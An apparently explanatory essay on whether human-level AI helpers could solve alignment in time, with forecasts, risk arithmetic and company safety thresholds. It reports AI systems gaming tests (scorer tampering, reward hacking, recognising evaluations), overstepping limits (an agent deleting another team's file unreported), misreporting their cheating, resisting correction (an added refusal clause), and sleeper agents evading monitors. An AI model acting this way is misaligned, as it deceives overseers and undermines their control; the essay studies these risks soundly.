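Alexander accepts that somebody could eventually build a "world-killer", an AI that has an inhuman goal and can invent superweapons by itself while hiding from people. But Einstein and von Neumann could not have done that, so he expects AIs as able as human geniuses to come first. He thinks people will probably be able to get useful work out of these intermediate AIs, because they may have no goals of their own, goals that match people's in familiar situations, or too little power to refuse. He suggests imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s.

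The most ambitious possibility is that millions of such AIs solve alignment after centuries of subjective time. Alexander also describes ways they could help without solving it. People might learn methods from their failures that mostly still work on the next generation, or the failures might frighten people into slowing down. Friendly AIs could also block a world-killing AI's weapons in advance, for example by warning that a certain virus could become a superpathogen and developing vaccines before any hostile AI could use it.

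His best argument is that an AI trying to destroy the world has to invent its weapons in secret, while the AIs helping people get all the computing power, data and experiments that people can give them. Even if attack and defence required equal ability, the defenders should succeed first.

Alexander then gives the pessimists' reply. Suppose an AI is trained to make cake, but a flaw in training makes it prefer a strange crystal of sugar and fat. If it is clever, it will keep making cake until nobody can stop it, like an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union and spends years getting into the CIA. If many intermediate AIs are sleeper agents of this kind, their solution to alignment will be convincing but wrong, and the AIs used to defend against world-killers will be sleeper agents too. People will learn only from AIs too stupid to hide their flaws.

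The reply also uses the argument about working conditions to support the opposite conclusion. A sleeper agent's employer would give it computers and ask it, as a member of the alignment team, to help design its own successor, so the agent would not have to work in secret on stolen machines.

### Useful but not yet dangerous

The ability to solve alignment may itself be dangerous. An alignment researcher has to understand how training produces goals, how a model could deceive its monitors and which evidence would fool a careful human. An AI that understood this would know how to avoid getting caught if it misbehaved. To do the research, it would also need access to training code and unreleased models, which an AI planning a takeover would want too.

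Still, knowing how to fool a monitor is only a small part of taking over the world. Alexander points out that an AI that needed people to run its power stations would have to either wait until robots ran the economy or invent nanotechnology that could replace human industry. The first premise therefore depends partly on how hard this nanotechnology is to invent. Some scientists think it is impossible. Yudkowsky thinks an AI only a little smarter than the best humans might invent it, and imagines a von Neumann-level AI secretly training a second AI to design it. Alexander concedes that if Yudkowsky is right, the time between AI that can solve alignment and AI that can kill everyone would be very short.

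The number of AI helpers affects both how safe and how useful they would be. One genius-level AI working at human speed would be fairly easy to contain, but would probably not be able to solve a problem in time if it has resisted human researchers for years. OpenAI and Alexander both had much larger workforces in mind, and Karnofsky fears a large population of fast human-level AIs. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* contrasts his kind of worry with the view that AI at this level would be a "relatively safe firehose of alignment data". Each view could be right about a different number of copies. A developer could start with a few helpers on isolated computers and add more as they passed checks, but this would use up some of the time that the second premise requires.

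### Enough time at that level

Estimates of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence range from less than a week to decades. Even a six-month gap would give each AI helper running at 100 times human speed the equivalent of 50 years to think, but the humans reviewing its work would not speed up.

Human-level AI that helps with alignment research can also speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose that human researchers would take 30 years to solve alignment and 20 to build superintelligence. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes three years and superintelligence takes two, so superintelligence still arrives before it can be aligned. Speeding up both equally doesn't change their order, so using AI to solve alignment first works only if AI helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, or if developers hold capabilities back.

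AI may well help capabilities research more than alignment research, because developers can often measure capability gains with a benchmark, while alignment gains are harder to recognise. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power was one way to favour alignment. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this argument circular. It would make sense if a slightly better model could provide defences that lasted for years, but not if every new model needed a still smarter one to guard against it.

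The AIs might slow AI development themselves, as the commenter on Byrnes's post about hardware suggested, because they would need a lot of subjective time to learn how to build smarter successors safely. Misaligned AIs would have this motive too, because a successor could abandon their goals just as they had abandoned their developers' goals.

This gives AIs a reason to work on alignment, but they would want to align the successor with themselves, which helps people only if the AIs already want what people want. They would also have to stop every company from training something smarter, and AIs able to do that would already have taken a lot of control. They could more easily refuse to help and explain why, but a company in a hurry might replace them with a more obedient model.

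### Whether the helpers would try to do good work

AI helpers don't have to share human values, as long as they do the research honestly. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a cake-making AI that might offer to show people what went wrong with its motivation in exchange for $1 million to spend on sugar crystals.

Some researchers think today's models already have fairly good values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want. He was still very worried about future models.

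*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples. The study put older Claude models in fictional situations where the AI could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%.

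A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked equally well with 1/28 as much text. The model trained on them behaved better when it had to act for itself, and it also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits.

These results are evidence about whether a research assistant would sabotage its employer's project when tempted, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would design a fair experiment in routine work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and say the methods may become less effective as models improve.

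A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 once scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations because it realised when it was being tested. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments could not have read about the blackmail scenario in their original training data, because Anthropic published it later. But they could still have guessed that a story about an engineer's affair was a test.

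Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey based this judgement on general experience rather than a single experiment. It is compatible with the May result, because some of the many kinds of training that Kutasov and colleagues tried carried over much better than others.

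In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Lindsey's warning is especially relevant to alignment research on new kinds of AI, which will keep putting AI helpers in unfamiliar situations.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures something closer to everyday research work. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free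 up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") gives cheating rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Some other models cheated far more often, up to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

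Even low rates add up over a long project. With a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 separate tasks, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55%. At 4.1% per task, it would be more than 98%. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one kind of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If that scenario were the one most like alignment research, the average would badly understate the risk of cheating in that research.

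Rates can be much higher on other work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. Hacking exercises reward finding a way around obstacles, so they may encourage cheating more than most research does.

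Cheating of this kind is different from a sleeper agent's long-term plan, but the two may be related. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A low score on the tracker is good evidence that a helper is not careless or lazy, but weak evidence about its loyalty, because the tracker could not reveal a patient sleeper agent.

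Lundqvist (2026) gives an anecdote from alignment research in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*. He used Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more *corrigible*, meaning more willing to let people correct it. He wanted the model to accept correction even in extreme cases, but Claude added an unrequested clause saying that a model might refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed, although the same method worked for other beliefs. When pressed, Claude admitted that it had added the clause and could find no recorded reason for it. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse work on tasks it dislikes, but an ordinary mistake would have had the same effect.

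### Whether people could judge the results

Lundqvist found the clause because his experiment gave a strange result. If the clause had made the method appear to work, he would have had less reason to look for it. A research group that investigates its failures more carefully than its successes will tend to keep the errors that favour its methods.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Alexander's example is calculus, which took Newton to invent but many high-school students can use and confirm. A friend objected that many students also understand Newton's theory of gravity, but it took Einstein to notice it was subtly wrong. An alignment method could similarly pass every test people thought of and still fail on the first superintelligence.

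How well people can check an AI's safety work depends on what it produces. If it produces a string of meaningless characters that it says will make the next model safe, people can only trust it, but they can test a tool for reading a model's goals on many models whose goals they already know. OpenAI's 2023 plan to train misaligned models on purpose would have allowed such tests. A tool that catches planted flaws might still miss flaws that arise by themselves in a much more capable system.

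People can also monitor how a helper reaches its conclusions, though this is getting harder. Developers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team therefore wants to monitor activity inside the model. Building tools for this would be a natural first task for AI helpers, because people could test the tools.

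Asking the AI helpers about their own behaviour is not reliable either. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Models that had cheated in the institute's hacking tests called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

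For now, people supervise the work closely. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 days of agent labour for every day of human labour, and Kahn reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A researcher can supervise three assistants, but researchers with a thousand each would have to leave most of the checking to other AIs, which might have the same flaws. The fourth premise would then depend on the third.

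People would also have to act on what they found. Alexander worries that if they caught one cake-making robot going wrong, they might decide that all the others were fine, as a car company might deny a fault and refuse a recall. He is "not too optimistic" that they would do better, though he was somewhat encouraged by how much the fairly mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people in early 2023.

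## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts and risk estimates

How long AI helpers would have for safety research depends on when human-level AI arrives and when superintelligence does. Many forecasters give only one date, for "AGI". In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg instead distinguished *minimal AGI*, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from *full AGI*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

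On 25 November 2026, Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is close to Genewein and colleagues' median-level AGI, whereas Legg's full AGI is much closer to von Neumann's level.

His DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis seems to expect AGI later, but by AGI he means a system with the full range of human abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects it in two to three years, or between the second half of 2028 and the second half of 2029. His proposed "Einstein Test" is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

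If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI still held, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's date for a system of roughly the same ability is one to five years earlier than that, although their headline forecasts make his look later. But Legg described the gap in the earlier interview and may have shortened it since.

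### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones separately. The least demanding is the *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR), TED-AI and ASI are more demanding. The table shows the group's headline medians, or the nearest equivalent. A dash means an update's headline figures did not cover that milestone.

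| Update | Automated coder | SAR | TED-AI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | – | – | Lifland: 60% chance within three years of the automated coder |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years sooner than in December | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: about the end of 2028 | – | – |
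| 10 November 2026 | – | All forecasters: 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

In the spring, the main evidence was faster progress in coding. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how often the time horizon doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4 months.

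Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce this to one-year tasks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the forecast forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his eighteen-month revision came from a new view of what the milestone requires, and the rest from faster progress towards it.

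In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

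time = 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value, which was uncertain. A METR study had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. The same formula gives October 2029 if the true uplift in August was 1.1, and September 2027 if it was 4.

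The three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They still disagreed about how late the automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The AI Futures Project also decided that, starting with its August forecasts, all its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for any. This makes it harder to tell how much of the change in the forecasts since December reflects new evidence.

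### The November revision

The biggest change came after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They estimate that the speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

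Until then, progress had been slower than that scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected the takeoff to take even longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

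All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, most of them would have said 2028 or later, and 2027 was the year Kokotajlo expected an automated coder.

When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, their median date for a SAR is February 2027. Extrapolating recent gains in AI's research judgement gives July or September, and extrapolating Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. Estimates based on staff reports of how much AI helps them give mid-2028.

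The February figure is the least reliable. It comes from a small part of a model that had given the observed speed-up a very low probability, and the forecasters have not settled on an explanation for the error. The agreement between the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the evidence behind them comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

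Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also writes that superintelligence could well arrive in 2027, but he counts a SAR or a TED-AI as superintelligence in that claim, while the AI Futures Project places both below ASI. He warns against treating "full superintelligence" in 2027 as the baseline.

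Even people who agree on a capability level may be predicting the dates of different events. Mowshowitz lists several that people call "timelines", including the first system with some ability, its effects on the physical world, the point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of everyone. He reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That warning doesn't imply a date for superintelligence, because human-level systems alone could carry out a takeover.

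### What surveys of experts asked

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than those in the previous year's survey.

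Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year difference by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But for both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job, and the two dates should have been close together. Most of the difference probably comes from the examples each phrase brings to mind. The word "tasks" may make researchers think of translation and coding, while "occupations" may make them think of surgeons and plumbers.

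The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by a given year, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The 13-year change between the two surveys is about the same size, but it compares answers to the same questions.

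An older survey suggests that expert opinion had changed little before then. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The newest survey with a precise definition of AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the institute's own panel would agree that such a system existed.

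The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100. If we include the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%. The experts' estimates under that assumption were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057.

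The difference in definitions cannot explain why this date is so much later than the AI Futures Project's. A TED-AI has to match the top experts, which is harder than outperforming the 90th-percentile professional, so the panel's date should be earlier than the project's, but it is decades later. Some of the gap comes from the other conditions. The panel had to allow for regulation, cost and its own reluctance to agree, while the project assumed that nobody would slow development. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But these conditions would have to add more than twenty years to explain the whole gap, so much of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve.

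Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts in general. Different definitions cause some of the disagreement, but people with the same training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree widely.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for six months ahead generally took six to eighteen months. But an 18-month record is better evidence about the next two years than about 2050, and none of the forecasts Todd scored was about superintelligence.

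### Two people who both say 30%

Estimates of risk have the same problem as estimates of dates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their answers don't show whether the researchers feared human-level AI, superintelligence or both.

A simple formula separates the two:

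total risk = q + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the chance of a catastrophe while AI is at human level, and r is the chance of one from superintelligence if humanity survives the human-level stage. The factor (1 − q) is the chance that humanity survives that first stage.

Suppose one person, Ana, mostly fears large populations of human-level AIs and the people who might command them. Suppose another, Ben, thinks society can probably contain such systems but expects a superintelligence to be very hard to align.

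| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at human level (q) | 25% | 2% |
| Chance at superintelligence, after surviving that (r) | 6.7% | 28.6% |
| Total risk | 30% | 30% |
| Total if some programme halved q | 18% | 29% |
| Total if some programme halved r | 28% | 16% |
| Total after surviving the whole human-level stage | 6.7% | 28.6% |

Ana and Ben would both answer "30%" in a survey, but they should spend money very differently. Ana would pay for monitoring, computer security and safeguards against coups. Ben thinks a programme that made human-level AI twice as safe would reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point. He would rather fund alignment methods that still work when people cannot check a system's answers, or an agreement not to build superintelligence.

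Ana and Ben should also react differently to years without a catastrophe. If the human-level stage lasts ten years and the danger is the same each year, Ana's 25% amounts to about 2.8% a year. After five years without a catastrophe, her total falls from 30% to 19% because half of the dangerous period is over, while Ben's falls only from 30% to 29%.

Ana can also learn from how those years went. If AIs kept attempting break-ins and people stopped them easily, she could lower her estimate for the next five years. If people stopped them only by luck, she should raise it, even though nothing terrible happened.

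Ben learns much less from a quiet decade, because he expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win. Suppose he thinks a quiet decade is 90% likely if the coming superintelligence will be safe and 80% likely if it will cause a catastrophe. Ten quiet years would then lower his r from 28.6% to about 26%. A good test of the system's goals would reassure him more. If safe systems passed it 90% of the time and dangerous ones only 20% of the time, a pass would lower r to about 8%. But it would be hard to know that dangerous systems pass only 20% of the time, since a capable one might recognise the test.

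The expected time between the two levels can also change the split. If Ana came to expect superintelligence one year after human-level AI instead of ten, her q would drop to 2.8%. With r unchanged, her total would drop to about 9%, but she would have little reason to feel safer, because researchers would have nine fewer years to prepare. If she therefore raised r to 28%, her total would return to 30% and her numbers would nearly match Ben's. News like METR's could move someone from Ana's numbers to Ben's without changing their view of how dangerous a year of human-level AI is.

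A change of vocabulary could also change the estimates. Suppose 20 of Ana's 25 percentage points come from catastrophes caused by huge populations of very fast AIs, none cleverer than von Neumann. Karnofsky would count such a catastrophe as human-level, but Genewein and colleagues would call the population a superintelligence. If Ana adopted their definition, her q would fall to 5% and her r would rise to 26%, although she still expected the same events. Comparing two people's estimates for each level therefore requires checking which level each person assigned these populations to.

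The same ambiguity affects opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Ana and Ben could both be in that majority. Ana would want the slowdown before companies put millions of human-level AIs to work, while Ben might accept those AIs and want development to stop before anyone trained something much more capable.

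## Thresholds for specific abilities, and where policies draw the line

Each danger from AI depends on particular abilities, and a system could have those long before it matched people at everything else. The general levels of AI at which Ana and Ben think danger begins may therefore both be the wrong places to draw a line. AI's continued inability to do something people can do is reassuring only if the danger requires that ability.

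### Four abilities that "human-level" lumps together

People often expect AI to gain four abilities when it reaches human level: speeding up AI research dramatically, threatening a takeover, forming its own goals and transforming the economy. Critics of broad thresholds such as human level argue that AI rarely needs to match people at everything to do any of these.

AI research is the clearest case. A system with poor judgement about which ideas to try might make up for it by trying every promising one. People would still have to do whatever the system couldn't, which would slow the process. But imperfect assistants could make full automation achievable, so the important threshold comes before AI can do all the work. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people still did much of the research, which supports this.

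Human-level ability may not be enough either. A single AI as good as one researcher would add only the equivalent of one researcher. Any larger speed-up has to come from something machines already do better than people, such as running in many copies.

Whether an AI forms lasting goals may depend more on memory than on intelligence, and a developer could give a model a permanent store of notes without making it more intelligent. An AI might conclude that it could coerce people as soon as it could carry out cyberattacks on its own, even if it was very bad at running a business. AI that could do only 80% of jobs would not meet most definitions of AGI, but it would still greatly disrupt the economy.

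A machine can win at a game without a skill that looks essential. When a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match, in 1997, grandmasters probably still judged positions better, but the machine searched far more moves. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, played a leading Go program that could beat the best human professionals in ordinary play. He won 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones in a loop, a danger the program failed to detect.

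Computer security is a more worrying example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra reached the company's critical level for cyberattack skills. Yet Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, so it would have been too late to start worrying about cyberattacks once AI matched people at most tasks.

### Why broad levels still matter

Thresholds for single abilities can miss dangers that come from a combination. Suppose a takeover plan has five steps that need different abilities, and an AI would succeed at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. The whole plan would work about 7% of the time:

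0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

If the AI became as good at the fifth step as at the others, the plan would work 59% of the time, nine times as often as before. If that step were managing money, tests of hacking and persuasion would not detect the change. A threshold for general ability is a crude way to check whether the AI is still weak at any step.

Whether a test of one ability or a broad capability level is the better guide to danger depends on the harm. A break-in may depend on one scarce ability, so testing for that ability is useful. Broad levels are more informative about a takeover, which would probably require many abilities. Even then, lacking one of them might not hold an AI back for long if it could pay a person to do that part.

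### Anthropic's four thresholds

AI companies mostly use thresholds for specific abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets four, and none mentions AGI or superintelligence.

Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it lets a well-funded team develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help, so the higher threshold marks ability at the top of the human range, but in a single field.

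Another threshold, for misaligned AI, covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if their capacity for independent action and subterfuge is only "moderate". This is close to Karnofsky's threat model, because the danger comes as much from what people have entrusted to the AI as from its intelligence. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

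The fourth threshold is for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because very fast progress there could soon bring all the other dangers. There are two ways to cross the threshold. One is for models to be able to do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.

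Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because research labour has diminishing returns.

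The new rate has to be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. This last condition makes the threshold a warning about takeoff, since a single jump in speed that then levelled off would not count.

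### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic used a document for its stock market listing to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

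The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, had said that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores are "lagging indicators," a phrase Zinner quotes from the filing. By the time the scores show faster progress, the research behind the new models is already finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late.

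Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because the filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw much more, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things.

The announcement may still have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that the company had crossed the threshold. So even with a numerical definition and unusual access to the data, well-informed people could disagree by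 almost four months about when the crossing happened.

### What follows from crossing Anthropic's line

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. An earlier version of its policy included a pledge to pause, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped it in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in a unilateral promise while competitors were "blazing ahead".

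Under the present policy, the company plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including with tools that examine what happens inside them
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
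- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

Some of this work began before the announcement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons.

The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should show that even thieves backed by leading states would be unlikely to steal its models, and that no insider, including its chief executive, could get around its controls. It should also consider whether AI systems might have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if a careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would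 set the pace.

This argument is reasonable if rivals are close behind and would not also stop. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

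Thresholds were also meant to persuade others. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the new policy, Anthropic recalls hoping that crossing a threshold would give it evidence with which to urge other companies and governments to act. If that was the aim, a paragraph in a securities filing was an odd way to report a crossing. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

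### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's equivalents

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of dangerous ability. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The requirement during development matters for threat models in which the AI itself acts to cause harm, since it could do so before release.

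OpenAI's critical level for AI that improves AI also has a replacement test and an acceleration test. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had both too.

| Company | Replacement test | Acceleration test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost | Double the normal rate of progress, observed or expected |
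| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, after AI has been used to speed it up |

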